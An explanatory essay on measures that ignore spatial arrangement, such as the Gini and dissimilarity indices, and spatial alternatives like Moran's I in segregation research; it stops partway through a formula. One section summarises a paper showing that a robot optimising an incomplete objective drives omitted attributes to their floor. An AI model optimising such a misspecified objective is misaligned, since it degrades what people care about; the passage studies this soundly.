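# Objectives that ignore arrangement: what totals, averages and inequality indices miss

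## What it means for an objective to ignore arrangement

Planners, regulators, markets and learning systems often try to raise or lower a single number, such as an average delay, a total area of wetland or a sum of rewards. That number is their objective. Many objectives keep the same value however their parts are arranged. A total acreage does not depend on where the acres lie, and a yearly sum does not depend on the order of the monthly amounts. But people often care about where and when things happen, and about who lives next to whom, so such an objective can hold steady or even improve while things get worse for them.

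Four regions along a road are enough to show the effect. Suppose they have equal populations and incomes of 1, 1, 3 and 3. Now let the two middle regions swap incomes, so that the row reads 1, 3, 1, 3. The total is 8 in both rows and the mean is 2. The Gini coefficient, an inequality index that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one holder has practically everything), adds up the absolute differences between all pairs of values and scales the result:

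G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

Here n is the number of values and μ is their mean. Four of the six pairs of regions differ by 2, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 16. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 2 = 64, so G is 0.25. The swap doesn't change G, because the formula includes every pair of regions regardless of where they are.

The sum of the absolute differences between regions that share a border depends on how the values are arranged. In the row 1, 1, 3, 3, only one pair of neighbors differs, by 2, so the sum is 2. In the row 1, 3, 1, 3, all three pairs of neighbors differ by 2, so the sum is 6.

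| Incomes along the road | Total | Mean | Gini | Sum of neighbour differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3, 3 (clustered) | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 3, 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 1, 3 (alternating) | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 6 |

Only three other rows are possible with the same incomes. They swap the 1s and 3s and give the same sums. People could reasonably disagree about which row is best. Someone in a poor region might like having rich neighbours because they bring jobs, or resent them because they push up rents. The total, the mean and the Gini are the same for every row, so they can't help anyone choose between the rows.

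### Invariance and anonymity

A permutation is a reordering of a list. A quantity is invariant under a change if the change leaves its value the same, and we call an objective "blind" to any change it is invariant under. The Gini index is blind to every permutation of incomes, but the sum of neighbour differences can change when incomes are reordered.

Economists deliberately make inequality indices ignore arrangement by imposing an axiom called anonymity, or symmetry, which requires a measure I to satisfy I(x) = I(Px) for every list of values x and every permutation P. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people, for whom the index must be the same whether their wealth is (5, 10) or (10, 5). The paper traces the axiom back through Anthony Atkinson's work of 1970 to Hugh Dalton in 1920. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017),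 a study of how to apportion seats in the US House of Representatives, equivalently states that the index depends only on the multiset of levels, meaning the list of values without its order.

Someone who distrusts the Gini might compute other indices alongside it. This does not help with arrangement, and the proof takes two lines. Let I₁, …, Iₘ be measures that are all invariant under permutation, and let F be any way of combining them, from a weighted sum to something far more elaborate. Then

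F(I₁(Px), …, Iₘ(Px)) = F(I₁(x), …, Iₘ(x)),

because every input to F is the same on both sides. So the combination is invariant too. The Theil index, which averages (xᵢ/μ) ln(xᵢ/μ), comes to about 0.131 for the clustered row and 0.131 for the alternating one. The Atkinson index, in the version that compares the geometric mean with the ordinary mean, comes to about 0.134 for both. These indices do carry information that the Gini lacks, since they weigh the bottom and the top of a distribution differently. None of it concerns who is next to whom.

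The same holds outside economics. *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems* (Matl, Hartl and Vidal, 2016) surveys how planners share driving work among delivery routes and compares six measures of fairness, from the largest workload to the Gini coefficient. All six ignore order, so a dispatcher could not tell from them which driver had the long route.

### The case for anonymity

The moral case for the anonymity axiom is that nobody should count for more because of who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought it self-evident that one individual's good has no more importance than another's when viewed from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The practical case is that, without the axiom, an official could lower measured inequality by taking a fortune from one family and giving it to a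 favoured one.

Justified partiality does little to weaken the case for anonymity as a rule for public statistics. Critics of impartiality point out that parents owe their own children special care and that most people think loyalty to friends is a virtue. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common-sense views require impartiality mainly of people in particular roles, such as judges, umpires and representatives of public institutions. These are roughly the people who use an inequality index.

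A harder objection is that the units may differ in ways that ought to matter. Matl and colleagues warn that an anonymous measure is unsuitable, without adjustment, when recipients have different needs, rights or preferences, though nearly all the routing studies they survey use anonymous models. One adjustment they describe is to set a target for each recipient and measure departures from the targets, in which case an equal split may no longer be the best one. Philosophers make a related distinction between equal treatment and treatment as equals. A court that gave every accused person a year in jail would treat them equally but not as equals, because it would ignore whether each was guilty, which bears on what they deserve.

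An anonymous measure might ignore people's names and also other facts about them. The moral case for anonymity supports ignoring names. Whether it also supports ignoring where people live or who their neighbours are depends on exactly what the axiom lets us swap between people.

### Moving values and renaming places

If the regions in the clustered row are numbered 1 to 4 along the road, the neighbouring pairs are 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Swapping the incomes of regions 2 and 3 without moving the regions changes the list to (1, 3, 1, 3) and raises the neighbour sum from 2 to 6.

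If the incomes stay where they are and regions 2 and 3 only swap names, the list of incomes in order of name is again (1, 3, 1, 3). But the neighbouring pairs also change, to 1–3, 3–2 and 2–4. The differences across them are 0, 2 and 0, so the sum is still 2, as it should be, because no income has moved.

Renaming of this kind, in which every unit keeps both its value and its neighbours, is joint relabelling. Engineers who build graph neural networks, which are learning systems that take a network of connected points as input, require their models to be invariant under it. Veličković (2023), in *Everything is Connected*, writes the condition as

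f(PX, PAPᵀ) = f(X, A),

where X holds the values and A is a table with a 1 wherever two units are neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. The reason is mundane: a computer has to store the points in some order, the order is arbitrary, and the output should not depend on it. The sum of neighbour differences, which in this notation is

D(x, A) = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

meets the condition, because renaming only shuffles the terms of the sum. Yet it changes when x moves and A stays fixed. A measure can therefore be strictly impartial about names and still respond to structure. Moran's I, the most widely used single number for spatial autocorrelation (the degree to which neighbouring places have similar values), has the same property.

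The formula for D also shows how it differs from the Gini. If every pair of regions counts as neighbours, D is the sum over all six pairs, which is 8 for both rows, and dividing by n²μ = 32 gives the Gini of 0.25. D then can't detect arrangement, because every region is next to every other. Pairs that actually share a border contribute 2 of that 8 in the clustered row and 6 in the alternating row. Splitting the Gini into neighbour and non-neighbour parts relies on this distinction. Removing all connections also discards structure. Veličković shows that a graph neural network with no connections reduces to a model that processes each point by itself before pooling the results.

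D also misses some differences in arrangement. It equals 2 for both 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3, 3, 1, 1, although the poor live at opposite ends of the road in the two rows. This difference matters if the only hospital is at one end.

Economists have made the same distinction on moral grounds. Standard anonymity reassigns well-being among people while holding every other fact about them fixed. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's *Multi-Profile Welfarism* (2004) argues that this makes the axiom less attractive than it looks, because some of those facts, such as being hardworking, might justify special consideration. The three economists would move the personal facts along with the well-being. Their *Anonymous Single-Profile Welfarism* (2004) uses a small example to show how much this difference matters.

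| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | well-being 1, hardworking | well-being 0, not hardworking |
| y | well-being 0, hardworking | well-being 1, not hardworking |
| z | well-being 0, not hardworking | well-being 1, hardworking |

Standard anonymity treats x and y as equally good, so it rules out preferring the outcome in which the hard worker does well. The joint version compares x only with z, where the two people have exchanged everything except their names, and leaves open whether x is better than y.

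Getting from the joint version back to full blindness requires a further premise, Pareto indifference, which is the principle that two outcomes are equally good if each person is equally well off in both. Each person has the same well-being in z as in y, so z and y are equally good. The joint axiom makes x and z equally good, so x and y are equally good too. Pareto indifference, not impartiality alone, therefore excludes the personal facts. The argument also requires that outcomes like z exist, which Blackorby and colleagues secure with a "richness" condition.

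The example applies directly to the four regions if "hardworking" is replaced with "lives beside a rich region." Pareto indifference concerns well-being, while the Gini in the example measures income. If living beside a rich region changes how well a person's life goes, then moving incomes around the map changes well-being, and the premise does not apply. The welfarist argument, even if accepted in full, therefore gives no reason to think that an income index, let alone a count of acres, captures all that matters. *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism* (2024) has a more general starting point and reaches the compatible conclusion that only some formulations of anonymity are fundamental requirements of impartiality.

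*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) studies a milder axiom than Anonymity. Anonymity makes any distribution exactly as good as each of its permutations. Permutation Invariance requires only that if one distribution is at least as good as another, this remains true after the same permutation is applied to both. The two axioms are not equivalent in infinite populations, but they are equivalent for a numerical score on a finite list, so the milder axiom leaves no extra room for arrangement there. The four regions show why. Suppose the clustered row scored better than the alternating row. Swapping the middle regions in both turns each row into the other, so the alternating row would also have to score better, which is a contradiction. A score can take account of arrangement only if the neighbours move together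 with the values.

### What optimisation does with a blind objective

An index that ignores arrangement does little harm in a statistical yearbook, where a reader can look at a map on the facing page. It can do more harm when someone optimises it, because the units have to go somewhere and the objective gives no reason to prefer one place to another. Cost usually decides where they go, though convenience or the order in which software tries the options can decide it instead.

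Suppose a rule requires a developer to provide one unit of parkland, and two sites qualify. The site in town costs 10 and the site at the edge costs 4. Both count equally under the rule, so the developer picks the edge. An agency with no interest in saving money would also pick the edge, because with a budget of 20 it can report either two units in town or five at the edge, and five is the better score.

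The developer's choice of the cheaper edge site is a mistake only if the town site's extra value to residents is greater than its extra cost, which here is 6. If residents value the town site at 15 and the edge site at 5, the town site is worth 5 more than it costs and the edge site only 1 more, so the developer's choice gives up 4 in net value. If they value the town site at 9 instead, it is worth 1 less than it costs, and the edge site is the right choice even though residents like it less.

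Over many such choices, the result depends on how cost and value are correlated. If they are unrelated, cheap sites are on average as good as expensive ones, and choosing by price saves money without losing value. If people prefer the cheap sites, the blind objective does even better. But if people tend to value cheap sites less, the choices are biased in the same direction, so the losses add up, whereas random errors would have cancelled.

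There is some reason to expect this last pattern, though it is far from conclusive. Land in town is expensive partly because people want to be there, so its price already reflects some of what they value. But a site can also be expensive because it is steep or contaminated, which people don't value.

### Attributes left out of an objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a stronger result about incomplete objectives, but it may not carry straight over to arrangement. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only J < L of them. The person's utility is continuous and strictly increasing in all L attributes, so more of any attribute is always better. The robot's objective is continuous and strictly increasing in the J attributes it includes. Resources are limited by a constraint that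 is also strictly increasing, so more of any attribute always uses up some resources. Each attribute has a minimum value.

Under these assumptions, if the optimisation settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and improve its score, so the state would not be final. According to the paper, this result is unsurprising, and the final state may not even be a poor one.

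The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete objective must lead to a poor outcome. Suppose that, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however low, and any incomplete objective of this kind, optimisation drives utility to that level or below, provided that the lowest possible value of an attribute the objective omits is low enough. The paper shows that the compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

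Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. With a floor of zero on each, the best state has 5 of everything, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is limited because zero is not a very low floor.

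How well these assumptions apply to arrangement depends on the case. The first, that more is always better, fits a quantity such as "parkland within walking distance of homes", but fits badly where people disagree about which arrangement they want, as they might over whether rich and poor regions should alternate along a road.

The resource assumption matters more. The theorem's logic applies to arrangement when a good arrangement uses resources that could otherwise raise the score. This is true of the two park sites, since a unit in town uses money that could have bought two and a half units at the edge. It is not true of the four-region example, where going from the clustered row to the alternating one uses no income. Worsening the arrangement there frees nothing that could raise the score, so the step on which the proof depends fails. Optimising the score then doesn't favour a worse arrangement,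 and may produce either a good row or a bad one.

A fixed set of values has a finite number of arrangements, so there is a limit to how bad the worst one can be. With these four incomes, the neighbour sum cannot go below 2 or above 6. The model's guarantee of unlimited loss therefore does not carry over. The slide towards the worst arrangement does, and the harm depends on how bad that arrangement is. The model also treats attributes as continuous, whereas placement comes in whole units, though this hardly matters when there are many small units. Finally, the model assumes an optimiser that never stops. Real developers and agencies stop when they have met the target, which should leave some good arrangement in place simply because nobody has changed it. Stopping early can also be a deliberate safeguard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell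 among several works that discuss limiting optimisation power to reduce the risks of misspecified objectives.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to hold the unmentioned attributes constant while the robot works, which they concede is hard when nobody has a full list of them. The second is to keep revising the objective so that it always mentions the attributes people care about most at the time. They prove that if optimisation is slow enough and wastes nothing, the second remedy yields steady improvement until the most important attributes matter equally.

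Theory supports a conditional hypothesis about objectives that ignore arrangement. If units count equally but are cheapest in the places or at the times that people value least, optimisation should move them there and leave people with a worse arrangement than they would have had without it. Evidence against this hypothesis would include a market that moved units to cheap places that turned out to be just as good, or left them roughly where they were. The most useful evidence would show where the units went, what they cost there, and what people lost or gained by the move.

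## Residential segregation and the checkerboard problem

Researchers who measure residential segregation want to know how far apart different groups live. Since the 1950s their most popular measure has been the dissimilarity index, which takes no account of where in the city each group's neighbourhoods lie. For a Black and a white population, the formula is

Dissimilarity = ½ Σᵢ |bᵢ/B − wᵢ/W|

where bᵢ and wᵢ are the numbers of Black and white residents in area i, and B and W are the totals for the city. Each term compares an area's share of the city's Black population with its share of the white population. The index is 0 if every area has the same mix and 1 if no area contains both groups.

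Suppose a city has sixteen blocks in a four-by-four square, with 100 people in each. Eight blocks are all Black and eight are all white. An all-Black block holds one eighth of the city's Black residents and none of its white ones, so its term is 1/8. The term for an all-white block is also 1/8. The sixteen terms add up to 2, and the index is half of that, or 1. The calculation doesn't use the blocks' locations, so the index is 1 whether Black and white blocks alternate like the squares of a checkerboard or Black residents fill the western half of the city and white residents the eastern half.

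The sociologist Michael White named this the checkerboard problem in 1983. Oka and Wong (2015) describe the flaw more generally in *Spatializing Segregation Measures*, noting that exchanging the entire populations of two areas does not change the index. Similarly, the Gini coefficient does not change when two people swap incomes. But residents would notice the difference between the two arrangements. If each school serves a two-by-two group of blocks, every school in the checkerboard city can be half Black and half white, while every school in the divided city has pupils from only one group.

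The index measures something useful, the share of the minority who would have to move for every area to have the same mix, as Morrill (1991) explains in *On the Measure of Geographic Segregation*. In Indianapolis it was 0.74, so 115,000 Black residents would have had to move, or 91,500 people from each group if the two groups exchanged places so that no area emptied. But the index doesn't measure how far people would have to move. In the sixteen-block city, 400 Black and 400 white residents would have to exchange places under either arrangement. In the checkerboard they could all move to an adjacent block, but in the divided city they would have to move two blocks on average.

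In 1981, Jakubs proposed an index that measures this travel as a share of the travel that the most segregated arrangement would require. Morrill tried it on three test maps, each a quarter Black, with no mixed areas. Dissimilarity was 100 per cent on all three, but the travel index was 100 for a single Black cluster, 50 for four clusters and 20 for twenty-five.

### Spatial weights and Moran's I

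A measure that responds to arrangement needs a record of which places are close to which. Geographers call this record a spatial weights matrix. The simplest version is the table of 1s and 0s that recorded neighbours on the four-region road. In general, the entry aᵢⱼ is the weight of area j as a neighbour of area i, and it can also reflect distance or the length of the shared border.

Moran's I, which the statistician P. A. P. Moran introduced in 1950, combines such a table with a value for each area:

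I = (n/S) × [Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (vᵢ − v̄)(vⱼ − v̄)] / [Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²]

Here vᵢ is the value in area i, such as its income or its percentage of Black residents, and v̄ is the average over the n areas. The product (vᵢ − v̄)(vⱼ − v̄) is positive if both areas are above average or both are below, and negative if one is above and the other below. Multiplying by aᵢⱼ removes the pairs that are not neighbours. S is the sum of all the weights aᵢⱼ, so the numerator divided by S is the average product for neighbours. The denominator divided by n is the variance, or average squared deviation. Moran's I is the average product for neighbours divided by the variance.

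In the row 1, 1, 3, 3, the deviations from the mean are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The products across the three borders are 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 1. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it is 2. S is 6 and the squared deviations add up to 4, so I = (4/6) × (2/4) = 1/3. In the row 1, 3, 1, 3, every border has a product of −1, so the double sum is −6 and I = (4/6) × (−6/4) = −1.

A positive score usually means that similar values cluster, and a negative score that they alternate. If chance alone decides which area gets which value, the expected score is −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of areas. For four regions this is −1/3, which matches the average score of the six possible rows of two 1s and two 3s. With thousands of areas, the difference from zero is negligible.

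The score also depends on the weights. Row standardisation, a common variant, divides each area's weights by its number of neighbours, so that every area has the same total influence. Duchin, Murphy and Weighill (2021), in *Measuring Segregation via Analysis on Graphs*, recommend the less familiar Metropolis–Hastings weights. These give each border a weight of 1 divided by the larger of the two areas' neighbour counts, and give each area a weight on itself that brings its total to 1.

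| Weights | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each neighbour | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Row-standardised | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |

All three versions put the rows in the same order, but they give different results for whether 1, 3, 3, 1 has any pattern and how strongly the last row alternates.

### What Moran's I leaves out

Moran's I solves the checkerboard problem, but unlike the dissimilarity index, it does not reflect how much neighbourhoods differ in composition. Duchin and colleagues describe one city whose east side is 100 per cent Hispanic and whose west side is 0 per cent, and another where the figures are 51 and 49 per cent. The first city is far more segregated, but the two have the same Moran's I. Deviations from the mean are fifty times smaller in the second city, so the products of deviations in the numerator and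 the squared deviations in the denominator both shrink by a factor of 2,500, and the ratio stays the same.

The sixteen-block city shows how the two measures complement each other.

| City | Dissimilarity | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves, 100% and 0% Black | 1 | 0.67 |
| Checkerboard, 100% and 0% | 1 | −1 |
| Two halves, 51% and 49% | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Checkerboard, 51% and 49% | 0.02 | −1 |

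Dissimilarity depends on how much the blocks differ, while Moran's I depends on where those blocks are. A planner who tried to minimise Moran's I would prefer the checkerboard of single-group blocks to any other arrangement of them. The planner would also gain nothing by changing the shares in the divided city's blocks from 100 and 0 per cent to 51 and 49 per cent. Morrill objected to spatial autocorrelation on similar grounds. His map with twenty-five clusters scored −0.58, although Black and white residents still lived apart at a local level.

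As with the sum of neighbour differences, reversing high and low values doesn't change the score, because every deviation changes sign and every product of two deviations stays the same. A poor city with one rich district therefore scores the same as a rich city with one poor district in the same place.

Scores near zero are particularly hard to interpret. Duchin and colleagues show two maps that score exactly 0. One looks close to random, while the other has a large cluster and a small checkerboard, which cancel each other out in the score.

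### How the units change the score

Merging the blocks of a checkerboard into two-by-two units gives every unit the same mix. Although nobody has moved, dissimilarity falls from 1 to 0, and Duchin and colleagues report that Moran's I goes from about −1 to about 0. Geographers call this dependence on how the map is divided the modifiable areal unit problem, which *The MAUP Effect* (2025) traces to work by Openshaw and Taylor in 1979.

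Dissimilarity can also change when the units stay the same size but their boundaries move. Morrill slid the grid half a cell to the right across his three test maps, without moving any residents. Dissimilarity fell from 100 on each map to 90 for the single cluster, 74 for four clusters and 50 for twenty-five. The result depended more on the grid's position when the pattern was finer.

Sources disagree about what Moran's I should be on a perfectly even map. Morrill gives 1.0 for a city in which every area is 25 per cent Black. *Clustering Propensity* (Alvarez, Duchin and colleagues, 2018) gives 0 for the evenly mixed map that results from merging a checkerboard. The formula gives 0/0, since no area deviates from the mean. Duchin and colleagues point out that with tiny deviations, the score can take any attainable value, depending on where the deviations lie. So in a nearly integrated city,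 the index mostly reflects the arrangement of differences too small to matter.

The attainable values of Moran's I also depend on the map. Duchin and colleagues computed the limits for the state of Georgia and found that they extend beyond the range from −1 to 1, even with row-standardised weights. Geographers often treat the index as a scale from −1 to 1, and the user guide for ArcGIS, the dominant spatial statistics software, incorrectly states that row-standardised weights always keep it in that range.

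| Georgia divided into | Number of units | Range, 1 for each neighbour | Range, row-standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census blocks | 291,086 | −1.10 to 1.45 | −1.10 to 1.22 |
| Block groups | 5,533 | −0.70 to 1.15 | −0.75 to 1.03 |
| Counties | 159 | −0.58 to 1.08 | −0.77 to 1.03 |

The limits exceed 1 because some units have many more neighbours than others. In extreme cases, a census block covers a lake or bay and touches dozens of blocks along the shore. One Georgia block has 92 neighbours, while the average is fewer than ten. High values on a few such units can dominate the sum over borders while adding little to the variance.

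A score of 0.9 is therefore closer to the maximum on one map than on another. Duchin and colleagues advise against inferring from a higher Moran's I that one city is more segregated than another, at least with the two usual kinds of weights. Metropolis–Hastings weights, by contrast, keep the score between −1 and 1. They also give it a fairly intuitive meaning, since it measures how much of the original pattern would survive if members of a group took one step of a random walk between adjacent areas.

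### Other ways to bring in the map

A common fix is to replace each area's population with a weighted average of the populations around it, then compute an ordinary index. Reardon and O'Sullivan set out this approach in 2004, and *Measuring Diversity and Segregation with Convex Functions* (Chodrow, 2026) describes it as standard in quantitative sociology. Oka and Wong use a simple version that adds each area's residents to those of the areas next to it. For the sixteen-block city, this gives a dissimilarity of 0.75 when the groups live in separate halves and 0.5 when they form a checkerboard.

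The checkerboard's score should arguably be lower. An all-Black block in the middle of it has four all-white neighbours, so the block and its neighbours together are 80 per cent white. This reversal of the block's own make-up registers as unevenness in the index. Giving each block more weight than its neighbours would reduce the effect.

To smooth the data, the analyst must choose how far a neighbourhood extends. *Do measures matter?* compared 231 US metropolitan areas in 2000 and found that measured segregation was highest with a radius of 500 metres and fell steadily as the radius grew. Census tracts gave about the same levels as a 2,000-metre radius. The ranking of cities changed much less, with correlations of 0.9 to 0.95 for dissimilarity. The choice of radius therefore matters more for meeting a fixed target than for identifying the most segregated cities.

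Alvarez and colleagues take a different approach and count contacts between people. Their clustering propensity scores treat everyone in the same or an adjacent unit as a neighbour. For groups with xᵢ and yᵢ members in unit i, they define

⟨x, y⟩ = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ + Σ (xᵢyⱼ + xⱼyᵢ),

where the last sum runs over adjacent pairs of units. The "half-edge" score is then

½ [⟨x, x⟩ / (⟨x, x⟩ + ⟨x, y⟩) + ⟨y, y⟩ / (⟨y, y⟩ + ⟨x, y⟩)].

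Each fraction is roughly the chance that a random neighbour of a group member belongs to the same group, and the score is the average of the two. In the sixteen-block city, the score is 0.875 for the halves and 0.25 for the checkerboard. If each block is split 51 to 49 per cent, both arrangements score almost exactly 0.5, the value for an even mix. The score therefore reflects both how much the blocks differ and where they are, but a middling score does not show which of the two is responsible.

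The analyst has to choose how much weight to give contacts within a unit relative to contacts across a border. A large enough weight makes the score ignore adjacency, but across 100 US metropolitan areas, Alvarez and colleagues found that lowering the weight from 1 to 0 barely changed the rankings and raising it changed them modestly. A more serious weakness is that the score still depends on the size of the minority. Nearly all of the whitest areas scored about 0.5, the lowest value observed.

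In the same data, Chicago appears to have become either less segregated or slightly more so, depending on the measure. For non-white and Hispanic residents compared with everyone else, dissimilarity fell from 0.67 in 1990 to 0.56 in 2010, while Moran's I rose from 0.51 to 0.56. Both results could be right if the tracts became more alike while their remaining differences formed smoother patches. But the census also redrew some tracts during that period, which can alter either score.

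Chodrow starts from diversity and treats segregation as the diversity that a city has but its neighbourhoods lack. If f measures diversity, the Jensen information is

J = f(ȳ) − Σᵢ μᵢ f(yᵢ),

where yᵢ lists the groups' shares in area i, ȳ lists their shares in the whole city, and μᵢ is the fraction of the population living in area i. One choice for f is Shannon entropy, −Σ y ln y, which is 0 for a single group and ln 2, or about 0.69, for two equal groups. The sixteen-block city has a diversity of 0.69, but each block has none, so J is 0.69. This is true of both arrangements, so the basic measure has the checkerboard problem too. Chodrow describes three ways to add the map.

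Chodrow first applies smoothing and plots how J falls as the smoothing radius grows. In Atlanta and Detroit, considerable segregation remains even at a radius of 5 kilometres. In Washington it falls much faster, although Chodrow notes that this is partly because the city is smaller.

Merging areas works because J splits exactly into segregation between the merged areas and segregation within them. If the sixteen blocks are merged into four two-by-two districts, the total of 0.69 is entirely between districts in the divided city and entirely within them in the checkerboard. The modifiable areal unit problem, in which results depend on how areas are drawn, therefore becomes a way to learn about the scale of segregation. The analyst must still decide which areas to merge. Chodrow's algorithm repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that loses the least segregation between areas, but it isn't guaranteed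 to find the best map, and small changes in the data can shift its main boundaries.

The remaining extension measures how quickly the mix of groups changes around each point. It identifies borders between groups, as Chodrow shows for Milwaukee, and its average over a city is higher for a checkerboard than for a city with one group in each half. Because real data come in separate units, the analyst first has to smooth them into a continuous surface, which again requires choosing a radius.

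| Measure | Checkerboard | Two halves | What the analyst must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity | 1 | 1 | Units |
| Dissimilarity with pooled neighbours | 0.5 | 0.75 | Units, size of neighbourhood, weights |
| Half-edge score | 0.25 | 0.875 | Units, weight of contacts within a unit |
| Jensen information | 0.69 | 0.69 | Units, measure of diversity |
| Part of it between two-by-two districts | 0 | 0.69 | The above, and which areas to merge |

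*Measuring Spatial Clustering via Metropolis-Hastings Diffusion Distance* (Weighill and Williams, 2026) extends Moran's I from one step of a random walk to many. It counts the steps a group would need to spread almost evenly over the map. The count depends on the layout of the whole city, not only adjacent pairs, and across 100 US cities it detected differences in where Black residents live that Moran's I missed. The analyst has to define "almost evenly", and the result still depends on the units.

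Chodrow considers the search for the best segregation measure somewhat misguided, because at least two measures are needed to tell even a handful of toy cities apart. The table of 100 and 51 per cent cities supports this view. But two numbers are harder to optimise than one, because someone has to decide how to trade one off against the other.

### Segregation in European cities

Rüttenauer, Dederichs and Kretschmer (2025), in *Immigrant Residential Segregation in Europe*, apply a smoothed dissimilarity index to all 717 urban areas in 30 countries. They use census data from 2021 and 2022 on a grid of one-kilometre squares, which largely removes differences in how countries draw their districts. For immigrants and natives, the index amounts to

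Σₚ tₚ |πₚ − π| / (2Tπ(1 − π)),

where tₚ is the population at place p, πₚ is the immigrant share within one kilometre of it, π is the share in the whole urban area, and T is the total population.

Brussels scores 0.41, Amsterdam 0.31, London 0.30, Berlin 0.25, Paris 0.20 and Vilnius 0.12. Segregation is generally higher in western and northern Europe than in the south and east, but about 60 per cent of the variation is between cities in the same country.

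Segregation scores at radii of one and five kilometres are closely correlated, at 0.87, but several southern and eastern cities look much less segregated at the larger radius, while many in the west and north remain highly segregated. The southern and eastern cities are closer to a checkerboard, and those in the west and north are closer to a city split into two halves. The ordinary dissimilarity index cannot distinguish between these patterns.

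The outer boundary matters even more. Measuring only the core city, without the commuter belt, lowers the score for Brussels from 0.41 to 0.15 and the score for Amsterdam from 0.31 to 0.12. Much of the segregation is between diverse centres and suburbs with few immigrants, so a city government that measures only its own territory could accurately report low segregation.

### Clustering by choice and by force

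No value of any of these measures is best in itself, since the same map can arise for different reasons. People may live near others of their group because they want relatives, shops and places of worship close by, or because landlords and governments have kept them out of everywhere else.

Clustering can also help a group that didn't choose it. Alvarez and colleagues point out that with single-member districts, a minority needs some clustering to form a majority in any district. Fowler's *Race, space, and the geography of representation* describes how local and federal policies segregated Black residents of Philadelphia. The resulting concentration gave them opportunities to elect representatives but also made them vulnerable to gerrymandering, the drawing of district lines for political advantage. If such a community were dispersed, its segregation score would fall, but it might lose a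 seat.

Evidence about what residents want would help to distinguish clustering they chose from clustering imposed on them, but the European data provide it only indirectly. Rüttenauer and colleagues listed three causes from earlier research: a preference for living near one's own group, unequal housing budgets, and discrimination. They then ran thousands of regressions with different combinations of variables to see which associations were robust.

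Segregation was consistently lower where flats cost more. The researchers suggest that high prices leave households less room to act on discriminatory preferences. The association was stronger for immigrants from outside the European Union, who may face more hostility, and segregation was also higher where far-right parties had more voters. These findings point more to natives avoiding immigrants than to immigrants seeking each other out. There is some sign that immigrants do seek each other out, because segregation was also higher in cities with many recent arrivals, which the researchers connect with ethnic enclaves.

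Budgets seem to explain only part of the pattern. Segregation was higher where the unemployment rate of immigrants was further above that of natives, as one would expect if poorer households had fewer places to choose from. But it was also higher where employed immigrants had jobs of similar status to natives', the opposite of what one would expect if budgets alone explained segregation. These are correlations, and segregation may itself cause some of the inequality.

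Even good data on where people move would not show how strongly they prefer neighbours like themselves. In a model that the economist Thomas Schelling developed in the 1970s, households move when too few of their neighbours are like them. The model can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods even if every household would be content on a mixed street. A high segregation score is therefore compatible with mild preferences.

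Happenhofer, Loomba and colleagues (2026), in *Unified framework for measuring segregation resolves how social and geographical space jointly*, combined data on Facebook friendships between US regions with census and survey data. Using a statistical model to separate the effects of distance and group membership, they found that group membership did more than distance to keep groups apart. This suggests a considerable preference for friends of one's own group, though schools and workplaces also influence whom people meet, and a preference for similar friends doesn't necessarily imply a preference for similar neighbours.

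Happenhofer and colleagues imagine societies where the groups live in the same places, so every traditional measure of geographical segregation gives the same score. In one, people befriend whoever lives nearby and rarely anyone further away. In another, distance matters less and people favour their own group. Both have the same share of friendships between groups, but a housing policy that mixed the neighbourhoods could do much more to bring the groups together in the first society.

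## Income inequality: where the poor live, which group they belong to and whether they stay poor

The Gini coefficient does not change when the same incomes move between regions, between ethnic groups, or between people from one year to the next. Researchers have built separate measures to detect each of these changes.

### Where the poor live

Italy has a rich north and a poor south. In 2011 the Gini coefficient of output per head across its 110 provinces was 0.18, and Moran's I was 0.65, which indicates strong clustering. Randomly reassigning the same 110 figures among the provinces removes the divide between north and south and usually brings Moran's I close to zero, but the Gini doesn't change. In PySAL's *Gini-Based Measures of Spatial Inequality and Polarization*, a guide to open-source software for spatial statistics, the same test on the 32 Mexican states in 1940 gives a Gini of 0.354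 for both the real map and the shuffled one.

This is exactly true only if every province has equal weight. Statisticians often weight provinces by population, as they did for the Italian figure of 0.18. Moving a high income from a small province to a large one then gives that income to more people, so the weighted Gini stays the same only if each province's population is moved along with its income.

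Rey and Smith (2013), in *A spatial decomposition of the Gini coefficient*, proposed a way to bring back the map without giving up the Gini. They sorted the pairs of regions in its numerator into those that are neighbours and those that aren't:

Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| + Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − aᵢⱼ) |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

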